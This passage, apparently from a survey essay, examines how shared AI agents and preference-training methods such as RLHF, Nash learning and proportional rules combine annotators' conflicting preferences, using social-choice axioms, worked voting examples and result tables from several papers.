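The critics claim less than the charge suggests. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not use the two men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place. The no-betting paper offers no practical advice on regulating financial markets, according to the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015), which interviewed Gilboa about it. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic principle that citizens' unanimous decisions should be carried out. He thinks spurious unanimity probably creates a problem for the democratic principle too, but not one serious enough to call it into question.

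For a shared AI agent, then, much depends on who decides to bet. If Alice and Bob write the bet into the robot's instructions, the robot carries out their decision, and Mongin's argument gives it little reason to refuse. If a manufacturer works out their beliefs and utilities and programs the robot to bet on their behalf, the manufacturer is in the position of Mongin's observer and needs a better reason than their agreement. The defence from informed consent also fails if the principals are not informed, as in Critch's example of the recording software, or if the bet puts other people at risk.

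Overriding the principals may also lead them to reject the deal, though that isn't always a loss. If Alice and Bob could each buy a smaller cake worth 22, they would accept the bet but refuse a split. Two small cakes are worth 44 in total, while the bet is worth 30, and no shared belief about the colour would make both of them prefer the bet. If the robot doesn't offer the bet, they buy their own cakes and are together better off under any single forecast.

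The case is different for the two nations that are each 90% sure of winning a race for the whole cake. If each loses 5 by racing, each values the race at 27 − 5 = 22, so again they would accept the bet and refuse the split. An agent that offered only the split would therefore leave them to race. But racing is worth only 20 in total, because one nation wins 30 and both lose 5. If both nations thought that the colour and the race were even chances, each would expect 15 from the bet and 10 from the race. The bet therefore passes the no-betting test when compared with racing, although it fails when compared with a split.

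The designer can prevent this without offering the whole bet. An agent that carries out the bet with 30% probability and otherwise splits the cake is worth 22.1 to each nation by its own beliefs, which is just enough for both to join. The two nations' expected total is 37 under any single belief applied to both. Both would still prefer the full bet, so a designer who offers only this agent is overruling them, but less than one who insists on a split.

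## How preference training merges annotators who disagree

The rules compared so far all start from each principal's probabilities and utilities, but companies that train language models usually know neither. They have a large set of labels, each recording which of two outputs an annotator preferred, and the annotators often disagree. Preference training turns these labels into a single objective, so it has to resolve the disagreements, even if nobody chose a rule for doing so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, as an implicit rule for combining people's preferences.

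### From comparisons to one score

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two outputs and mark the better one. The developer fits a reward model to predict these comparisons from a score it gives each output. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

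The second step normally relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two outputs, the formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers a as

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

This is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. These scores also minimise the total loss, where each label for a over b adds ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

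Suppose that annotators compare only a and b, and that 60 of 100 labels favour a. The best-fitting difference between their scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. This describes people who each choose a 60% of the time well, but the fitted scores would be the same if the labels came from 60 people who would always choose a and 40 who would always choose b. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that this kind of fit suits annotators who are all estimating one truth with some error. It is harder to justify when they have different values.

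*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the annotator's identity as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The user's income would have explained the disagreement, but the reward model never receives it.

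Hidden context can also arise when one person judges by different standards on different occasions, or when a developer merges datasets with different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which some labels were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single number, and this revealed the conflict between the two goals even though the model was given no information about it. Penalizing outputs with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to give the higher score to a reply that complied with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

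### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival it beats in each voter's ranking. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and none to the last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs in the order of their Borda counts. They assume that annotators compare every pair of outputs equally often, that labels are unlimited, that any output may receive any score, and that the fit includes a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution.

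The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, a tiny change in one output's score must leave the total loss unchanged. Write p(a, c) for the share of labels that favour a over c, and σ for the logistic function. If we count each output as tying with itself, the condition for output a is

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) + k · r(a) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all outputs c and k is a positive constant from the penalty. Without the penalty, the wins that the scores predict for a would exactly equal its actual wins. The right-hand side is a's Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every output, so an output with more wins must have a higher score.

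This can put an output on top even though a majority prefers another. Suppose that 51 annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while 49 rank B first, C second and A third:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 51 | 102 | 51 | 0 |
| Points from the 49 | 0 | 98 | 49 |
| Borda total | 102 | 149 | 49 |

B gets the highest score by a wide margin, although 51 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B. With a negligible penalty and A's score set at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C. These scores match each output's total number of wins but not the results of the individual comparisons. They imply that A beats B only 33% of the time, when the true figure is 51%, and that B beats C 82% of the time, when it always does.

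Nobody ranks C first, but B wins only because C is included. Without C, A would beat B by 51 to 49. The developer's choice of which outputs to show annotators can therefore change which one the language model learns to produce. The choice of pairs can also change it, but in this example A overtakes B only if annotators compare those two about 25 times as often as they compare either one with C.

A utilitarian might still be happy with B. Choosing A gives 49 people their last choice, whereas choosing B gives everyone their first or second. If each annotator's utility runs from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the first, A's total is 51, and B's is 49 plus whatever the majority gets from it. B has the higher total unless the majority finds B almost as bad as C, with a utility below about 0.04 each.

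The Borda total equals Harsanyi's weighted sum, with equal weights, only if every annotator's utilities are evenly spaced and cover the same range, and we cannot tell from the labels whether they are. In the Pell Grant case, suppose leaving out the information raises the utility of each of 80 wealthier students by 1 and lowers that of each of 20 poorer students by 10. The labels favour leaving it out, by 80 to 20, even though an equally weighted sum favours keeping it in, by 200 to 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with ordinary least-squares regression on numerical utilities, which would converge to their average even with hidden context. But somebody would first have to put those utilities on a common scale.

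When an annotator labels a close comparison repeatedly, the labels will vary, and this variation reveals something about the intensity of the preference. But it measures intensity only relative to that person's own inconsistency. Someone who always gives the same answer produces the same labels whether the difference is trivial or enormous.

### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda count satisfies the unanimity condition. If every annotator ranks *a* above *b*, each of them gives *a* more points than *b*, so *a* has the higher total. For preference training, this result assumes that each output's score can be set independently. But a real reward model has to score outputs that no annotator has seen, so it computes scores from features of the prompt and the output. Changing one score therefore usually changes others.

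Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training chooses only the weights. They assume that each annotator also ranks outputs by a weighted sum of those features. Even under this assumption, they prove that a broad class of losses can produce a reward model that ranks output b above output a when every annotator prefers a. The class includes any convex loss that never falls as the preferred output's score drops further behind the other's, and any strictly convex loss. In both cases, some difference in scores must give a lower loss than a tie does. The class also includes the Bradley–Terry loss and two common alternatives, the hinge and exponential losses.

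Their construction begins with three outputs on which two groups of annotators have exactly opposite rankings, and then adds a slightly shifted copy of each output. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that copying a single output is enough. Here is a case of that kind, in which d is a near copy of c. Two-thirds of the annotators give the two features weights of 1 and 1, while the rest give them weights of −1 and 0:

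| Output | Features | Score for the two-thirds | Score for the one-third | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | (−0.01, 0.011) | 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Every annotator prefers d to c. The best-fitting weights are about 0.33 and 0.21, which put c slightly above d.

The two groups disagree about every comparison except the one between c and d. This keeps the fitted weights small, because a large difference between two scores adds a lot to the loss when some annotators prefer the lower-scoring output. If all the annotators agreed about everything, the fit could keep reducing the loss by scaling up the weights, until it ranked even c and d correctly despite their tiny difference. With small weights, c and d have almost the same score, so their comparison adds about ln 2 to each annotator's loss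 whichever scores higher. The comparisons with a and b involve much larger differences in features, so they determine the weights almost entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the size of the weights to a limited budget that goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve large differences.

The small number of features also matters. With two features and three outputs that don't lie on a line, the weights can produce any differences in score, so the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity. But once the weights set the scores of a, b and c, they also determine d's score. Some linear rewards do respect everyone's preference for d, including the one with the majority's own weights of 1 and 1, but minimising the loss gives different weights.

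The same example violates pairwise majority consistency, a second condition that Ge and colleagues consider. Under this condition, if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some choice of weights produces it, the fit should return it. Here the majority's ranking is a, b, d, c, but the fit returns a, b, c, d.

The theorem establishes that such cases exist, but not that they are common, and the reversal in the example is between two outputs that are nearly identical in the available features. Such a reversal could still matter in practice, for instance if one reply copies another but corrects a dangerous mistake, and the correction barely changes the features.

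### More flexible reward models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a reward model that can represent more than weighted sums doesn't remove the problem if its size is fixed in advance. Bradley–Terry training can still violate unanimity when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three annotators. It can also do so when the score comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of the network's parameters is suitably limited. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

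The counterexamples must include more outputs as the model becomes more flexible, though. For polynomials of degree n, the construction uses n(n + 1) + 2 outputs, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. This fits the Borda result, because a model flexible enough for a given set of outputs can assign them any scores.

The other remedy is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by the difference between the two outputs' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that a linear fit respects every unanimous preference, including those about outputs nobody has compared, if the differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two annotators have different weights. The proof covers Bradley–Terry and many other convex losses. If the lengths vary, covering the directions evenly is not enough. A developer can equalise the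 lengths by rescaling the differences, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more of them.

Majority consistency can still fail with such data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable here. If a share p of annotators has one set of weights and the rest have another, majority consistency would make the reward model switch completely from one set to the other as p crosses 50%. A compromise that changes gradually with p may be preferable. They also think the unanimity condition is most useful when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because large groups of annotators seldom all agree.

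Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far a reward would have to depart from linearity to satisfy both conditions. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each output's score and find the smallest total absolute slack that puts the preferred output ahead by at least a margin η in every unanimous or majority comparison. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop some of them but keep all the unanimous ones. Suppose three outputs have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. No weight on that feature can put the middle output first, but adding a slack of just over 1 to its score can.

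With m outputs, the smallest total slack is at most about ηm²/4, and in some cases at least half that. A linear reward can satisfy all the constraints without slack, for a small enough margin, if there is at most one more output than there are features and the features are in general position (no accidental alignments). Nasipuri and colleagues also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but the theorem still holds once it is corrected.

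The slack belongs to particular outputs, so it can't help to score new ones. A developer could use only the linear part, and Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 of the 2,710 groups, which gave them 2,000 statements, and described each statement with 768 features from a standard text encoder. They also repeated the test with fewer features. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each linear reward reversed:

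| Features | Unanimous: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous: slack method | All: Bradley–Terry | All: slack method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34 | 9.26 | 25.71 | 23.48 |
| 500 | 3.34 | 5.07 | 20.50 | 13.31 |
| 768 | 2.24 | 0.44 | 17.51 | 1.39 |

Reversals of unanimous preferences therefore do occur in practice, at least for linear rewards, although they become rarer as the number of features rises. The slack method reverses fewer preferences overall than Bradley–Terry in every row, but it reverses more unanimous ones with 150 or 500 features. The results measure how well each method reproduces the preferences it was fitted to, not how well it predicts people's views of new statements. Most of Bradley–Terry's reversals are of majority preferences that were not unanimous, and a method that approximates the Borda count will reverse some of these by design, as happened with A and B.

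Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that more detailed features reduce one of the two parts of a reward model's avoidable loss but can increase the other. The part they reduce is the embedding loss, which comes from features that fail to distinguish between outputs. The part they can increase is the agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score could reproduce even if the features were perfect. It can rise because more detailed features expose disagreements that cruder features had hidden.

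Dong and colleagues give an example with three replies. Two-thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. If the features cannot distinguish the first reply from the third, the two must have equal scores, so the reward model predicts an even split between them, when annotators actually split two to one. If the features distinguish all three, the model still cannot match all three preferences. Each two-to-one preference requires a score difference of ln 2, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 ln 2, but they always add up to zero.

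In this example, both reward models do best by giving all three replies the same score, so their total loss is the same, and the better features only move loss from the first part to the second. More generally, features that contain all the information in a cruder set can reproduce any score based on that set, so with unlimited data and no restriction on the scoring function, the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Dong and colleagues' lower bound adds a limit on how far apart the scores may be. In their experiments with synthetic data and three real datasets (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench), the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This is useful for choosing a reward model, but it probably reflects limits on data, training or the permitted scores, not an increase in loss that better features must always cause.

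### Unanimity about outputs and Pareto optimality of policies

The unanimity condition is a form of the Pareto principle, but a reward model that satisfies it may not lead to an ex ante Pareto-optimal policy. This is because the condition applies to annotators' rankings of finished outputs rather than to whole policies, including how they randomize, as ex ante Pareto optimality does.

Suppose three replies are worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) to two annotators, like the robot's three policies earlier. The annotators disagree about every pair, so the unanimity condition allows any scores, including ones that make the language model always produce the middle reply. Both annotators would again prefer a coin toss between the other two replies, which is worth 5 to each on average. If the middle reply were worth (6, 6), the rankings would be the same, but the coin toss would be worse for both.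 So the labels alone are not enough to determine which policies are Pareto optimal.

A violation of unanimity can also be harmless. In the example with four outputs, the reversal of c and d would not affect a language model that always produced a, and its policy would be Pareto optimal because a is the majority's favourite. But training usually penalises departures from the original model, which leaves every output with some probability. If c and d were equally likely before training, c would be slightly more likely than d afterwards, and every annotator would gain if the model produced d a little more often and c a little less.

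Preference training also has no counterpart to the cake bet. The labels don't record the annotators' probabilities, so an annotator whose predictions come true gains no weight. An annotator's influence depends instead on how many comparisons they label and which ones.

Beliefs can still affect the labels, because people often prefer a reply for the results they expect from it. Two annotators might both prefer a reply that recommends building Mongin's bridge, but for opposite reasons. The unanimity condition would require the reward model to score that reply above the alternative, even though the annotators' agreement is spurious.

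## The case for choosing the aggregation rule by social-choice axioms

Ordinary preference training comes close to the Borda count, even if its developers don't know that rule. Social choice theory studies how a group can turn individual preferences into one decision. It describes rules by axioms, which are conditions, such as the unanimity condition, that a rule must meet whatever people's preferences are. Several researchers in this field argue that developers should choose a rule openly and for its properties, because they cannot avoid using one.

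### What the programme asks of developers

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of this view in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They want developers to decide deliberately who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. They expect the result to be fairer and more widely accepted, and also more accurate, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. Their co-author Stuart Russell had earlier proved the theorem on shifting weights with Critch.

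Projects have so far recruited most annotators through labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues would instead start from everyone the system affects. A developer could draw a representative sample from that population, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Sorting replies alphabetically, for example, would be easy for annotators and usable in training, but it would reveal nothing about their values.

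For the last question, the paper proposes an explicit aggregation step. In one version, a jury ranks each set of replies, a stated voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply, then combines its predictions for a representative sample of the population. This could correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators, if the model also predicts well for the kinds of people who did little of the labelling. A developer could hold the simulated vote for every prompt, but with 10 candidate replies and 100 simulated voters, each answer would require 1,000 predicted ratings.

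The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the majority preference between each two options. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. These preferences form a cycle, so the rule drops the one with the narrowest margin, A over B, and B wins.

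Axioms alone cannot settle which rule is right, because no rule meets all the attractive ones. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, a rule makes one person a dictator if it always produces a complete ranking, respects unanimity, and ranks each pair only by how people rank that pair. Most non-dictatorial rules give up the last condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count is one of them, which is why a third output that nobody ranked first could let B beat A in the earlier example with 51 and 49 annotators. Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to ask which axioms matter for a given use. They are also unsure whether every annotator's vote should count equally, since some know more than others.

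### Rules that follow majorities

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the example with 51 and 49 annotators, A is the Condorcet winner, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest score. The Copeland rule ranks options by the number of head-to-head votes they win, so it always puts a Condorcet winner first.

Some developers may already use the Copeland rule without describing it as an aggregation rule. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent deployments reduce the labels for each pair to a single majority verdict before fitting the reward model. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit to those verdicts ranks outputs by their number of wins, which is the Copeland rule. But the developers discard the size of each majority as noise, so this practice is not evidence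 that any of them chose the rule for its axioms. Conitzer and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Anthropic as more principled, and contrast it with Anthropic's first set of written principles for training, which the company said it had chosen in a "fairly ad-hoc way" for research. Anthropic's later project, Collective Constitutional AI, drew on public input for these principles.

Ge and colleagues proved that ordinary loss functions can reverse a unanimous preference, and they designed a Copeland-based rule that never does. For first place, the rule considers only outputs that some weighted sum of the features could rank first without reversing any unanimous preference, and it picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. It then fills second place in the same way while keeping the first fixed, and so on. In the earlier example with four outputs, a has three wins, b two, d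 one and c none. Feature weights of 1 and 1 produce the order a, b, d, c, so the rule ranks d above c, as every annotator does.

The guarantee covers only the outputs that annotators have compared. Weights of 1 and 10 also produce the order a, b, d, c, but only one of the two sets of weights ranks b above a new output with features (0, 1.5). The rule also needs a majority judgment on every pair of outputs, and a thousand outputs make 499,500 pairs. It chooses among rankings by a series of feasibility checks, so a developer cannot directly use it as the loss in gradient-based training, which improves a model by many small adjustments.

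An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, try to remove this last obstacle with smooth losses that imitate voting rules. One imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. If g is the preferred output's score minus the other's, the loss for one label is

1/(1 + exp(g/τ)).

As τ approaches zero, the loss approaches 0 when the scores agree with the label and 1 when they don't, so the total loss approaches the number of contradicted labels. In the example with 51 and 49 annotators, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 98 labels, while the best ranking with B on top contradicts 100. The Kemeny rule therefore picks A.

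This loss never exceeds 1, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as a mistake gets larger. The bound stops a few lopsided comparisons from dominating the fit, but it also makes training harder. If the model ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin, a small change in the scores barely affects the loss, so training does little to correct the mistake.

The paper's other loss, meant to imitate the Copeland rule, has a weaker justification. It rewards a correct order by an amount that levels off as the gap between the scores grows, and it penalizes large gaps. The paper's limit theorem concerns the number of wins that the fitted scores imply, not the number of wins in the annotators' votes. If the levelling-off becomes abrupt and the penalty vanishes, the loss counts contradicted labels, as the Kemeny loss does.

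An and colleagues tested both losses on synthetic preferences over 5, 7 and 9 options, with a separate score for each option. The Copeland-style loss found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority, and the Kemeny-style loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. When the simulated annotators had different hidden values, Bradley–Terry often missed the Condorcet winner, while the Kemeny-style loss always found it. The tests did not involve language models or features that tie one option's score to another's.

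Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the comparisons instead. Their proof that a linear fit then respects unanimity rests on a simple geometric argument. When the differences between outputs have equal length and cover all directions evenly, each annotator's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the annotator's own. For a given length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose the fitted weights assigned no positive value to some change in the features that every annotator considers an improvement. Turning the weight vector towards that change, without altering its length, could then reduce its angle to every annotator's vector. Everyone's loss would fall, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

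Unlike the Copeland-based rule's guarantee, this one extends to outputs that nobody has compared. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that developers look for neglected directions with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. But evening out the data gives rare kinds of comparison as much influence as common ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether that is right, or whether the guarantee should reflect the comparisons that matter in a given application.

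### Lotteries when no output wins

Majority rules give little guidance when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three outputs in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-to-one majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is the same cycle as in Dong and colleagues' example, so the Bradley–Terry fit again gives all three outputs the same score. If training penalises departures from the original model, the tuned model keeps the original's probabilities. A model that produced A 80% of the time would still do so, although two-thirds of the annotators prefer C to A.

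A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over outputs that no other distribution beats. If we draw one output from it and one from any rival distribution, annotators prefer the first at least as often as the second. With three equal groups, the only such lottery gives each output a probability of one-third, as in rock, paper, scissors.

The rules differ more when the groups are unequal. This table adds a case in which they contain 40%, 35% and 25% of annotators, and includes the proportional rule described below:

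| Rule | Equal groups | Groups of 40%, 35% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Single score (Bradley–Terry) | Three-way tie | B, then A, then C |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | A, B, C ties with B, C, A and C, A, B | A, then B, then C |
| Maximal lottery | One-third each | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| Proportional rule | One-third each | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% |

In the second case, A leads B by 30 percentage points, B leads C by 50 and C leads A by 20. In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each output a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so here it chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. As a check, its average margin against always choosing A is zero, because the 20% chance of B, which loses to A by 30 points, offsets the 30% chance of C, which beats A by 20. B has the highest Bradley–Terry score but the lowest probability in the lottery.

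*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to a language model. The developer first trains a model to predict which of two replies annotators would prefer. The language model then plays a game against another policy, in which each produces a reply and the preferred one wins. A policy at the game's Nash equilibrium wins at least half the time against any opponent. Halpern and colleagues note that this policy is a maximal lottery when there is one prompt, finitely many possible replies and no penalty for departing from the original model. A standard linear program can find the lottery for a short list of replies, but for open-ended text, developers have to approximate it by training the model against opponents built from its earlier versions.

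The maximal lottery method keeps the pairwise preferences, so it does not have to force a cycle into a ranking. But it randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, so if 51 annotators rank A first and 49 rank it last, it always produces A.

### Giving each group its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects to this winner-takes-all behaviour. With two outputs, if support for one rises from 49% to 51%, both RLHF and Nash learning switch from never producing it to always producing it. The result may then depend on which few people the developer happened to recruit. The paper proposes giving each output a probability of at least some fraction α of the share of annotators who rank it first. Choosing an annotator at random and producing that person's favourite would achieve α = 1, but pairwise totals do not always show how many people rank each output first.

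The paper solves this by calculating an upper limit on that share. Anyone who ranks an output first votes for it in every comparison, so its first-choice share cannot exceed its lowest vote share against any rival. The rule makes each output's probability proportional to this limit. In the example with 51 and 49 annotators, the limits are 51% for A, 49% for B and zero for C, which match the true first-choice shares. They also match in both cases of the cycle. In general the limits add up to more than 100%, and α can fall as low as 1 divided by their sum. Kim and colleagues prove that with M outputs, no rule based on pairwise totals can guarantee an α above 2/M for every set of preferences.

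Their rule satisfies the unanimity condition, but it can still produce a policy that is not ex ante Pareto optimal, because everyone would expect to do better under another policy. In the earlier example, the three replies are worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) to the two annotators. Each reply wins half the votes in every comparison, so the rule gives each a probability of one-third, and each annotator expects about 4.7. A coin toss between the outer replies would give both of them 5. If the middle reply were worth (6, 6), each annotator would expect about 5.3 under the rule, but would get 6 if the policy always chose the middle reply.

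Always choosing a Condorcet winner also conflicts with proportionality, because it leaves no probability for the outputs that other people prefer. Kim and colleagues add a parameter β that shifts probability towards outputs with high limits. At β = 0 the rule is the one above, and as β grows it approaches a rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one.

They first tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on synthetic preferences among ten colours and on the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset of 52,000 prompts. The baseline for the language model was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate is the chance that annotators prefer the policy's output to that of a reference,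 a random film in the first test and the original model in the others. The last column gives the lowest ratio of any group's probability to its population share:

| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional, β = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Films | RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Colours | Proportional, β = 0 | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
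| Alpaca, by expertise | Proportional, β = 0 | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Alpaca, by expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Alpaca, by style | Proportional, β = 0 | 0.840 | 0.501 |
| Alpaca, by style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |

The film results show a clear trade-off, but the language-model results are weaker evidence for the method. In the colour test, the proportional rule still left one group with less than a tenth of its share. In the expertise test, it barely improved on DPO. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences for the Alpaca tests and sorted the replies into groups, which adds noise. The method needs about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

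### Near-duplicate outputs

A language model can phrase one answer in many ways, so the number of versions of each answer in the comparisons is partly accidental. Conitzer and colleagues consider this a serious problem for chatbots. In the earlier cycle with three equal groups, we can add a second version of A that half of each group ranks just above the original and half just below. C now has the highest Borda total. Adding up the average scores from one member of each group, C gets 5 points, each version of A gets 4.5, and B gets 4. The second version helps C because C beats both versions of A, and it hurts B because B loses to both.

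The maximal lottery handles this case well because the two versions of A share A's one-third. The proportional rule does not, because each of the four outputs has a limit of one-third and so gets a probability of 25%, and the model gives answer A half the time. With ten versions, it would give that answer 83% of the time. A developer who wants proportionality among opinions therefore has to group the replies by opinion first.

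Halpern and colleagues point out that even maximal lotteries are protected only against exact duplicates. Adding a reply that differs from an existing one, however slightly, can change the lottery. They describe a remedy for reward models by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each reply by the share of the space of possible replies that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-copies then split the weight that one would have had, so adding another has little effect on the scores. But this guarantee depends on the similarity measure. If the measure rates two replies as close when they differ only by the word "not", the method will treat opposite answers as near-copies.

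### Objectives that compare groups' utilities

Another family of methods estimates a reward function for each group and then combines the rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group, while Zhong and colleagues study several welfare functions for multiple parties, including the sum and the Nash product. These objectives can lead to different replies even when everyone agrees on the estimates:

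| Reply | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

The sum favours P, the product favours Q, and the worst-off objective favours R. The sum and the worst-off objective also depend on how the developer scales one group's rewards relative to the other's. If we multiply group 2's rewards by three, the sum favours R and the worst-off objective favours Q. The product still favours Q, because every product triples. The product needs no common unit, but it needs an agreed zero point for each group, such as what the group would get without a shared model.

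Protecting the worst-off group prevents the majority from ignoring a minority, but it sets no upper limit on how much other groups can lose. In the table, moving from Q to R gains group 2 one unit and loses group 1 two. The objective would still favour R if group 1 were larger and lost far more, as long as it did not become the worst off. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups, since dividing annotators more finely can create a new worst-off group. Kim and colleagues add that such methods generally require labels for group membership, which developers often lack, whereas their own rule needs only the comparisons.

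### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Someone who accepts Harsanyi's theorem, and so judges outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities, will ask why a good rule should respect majorities or first choices. In 2025, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied how badly a rule can do by that standard when its only input is annotators' comparisons of replies. They assume that each annotator's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1, and that annotators choose between replies by the Bradley–Terry formula, with each reply's score equal to η times its utility.

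The constant η measures how consistently people choose. At η = 1, an annotator who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and at η = 10 almost always. A policy's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest attainable average utility to the policy's average utility, over all utilities that fit the comparisons. A distortion of 3 means the policy might provide only a third of the highest attainable average.

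A small example shows where the loss comes from. Let η be 10, and suppose that 31% of annotators value reply a at 1 and reply b at 0, while the other 69% value a at 0 and b at 0.1. The first group almost always picks a, and the second picks b about 73% of the time, so b wins just over half of all comparisons. Bradley–Terry, Copeland, Kemeny and the maximal lottery all choose b, which has an average utility of 0.069. Reply a has an average utility of 0.31, about 4.5 times as much. A fair coin toss between the two would average 0.19, so always choosing a would be better by a factor of only 1.6, but the coin toss would violate the requirement to choose the Condorcet winner.

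Halpern and colleagues summarise the general bounds on distortion. With at least three replies and no penalty for departing from the original model, RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about η when η is large, and at most a constant times η². If each annotator supplies one comparison, every rule has a distortion of at least about η/2 for some set of utilities, and Nash learning achieves this lower limit. Nash learning's proven advantage over RLHF is therefore at least a factor of two for large η, and could be greater.

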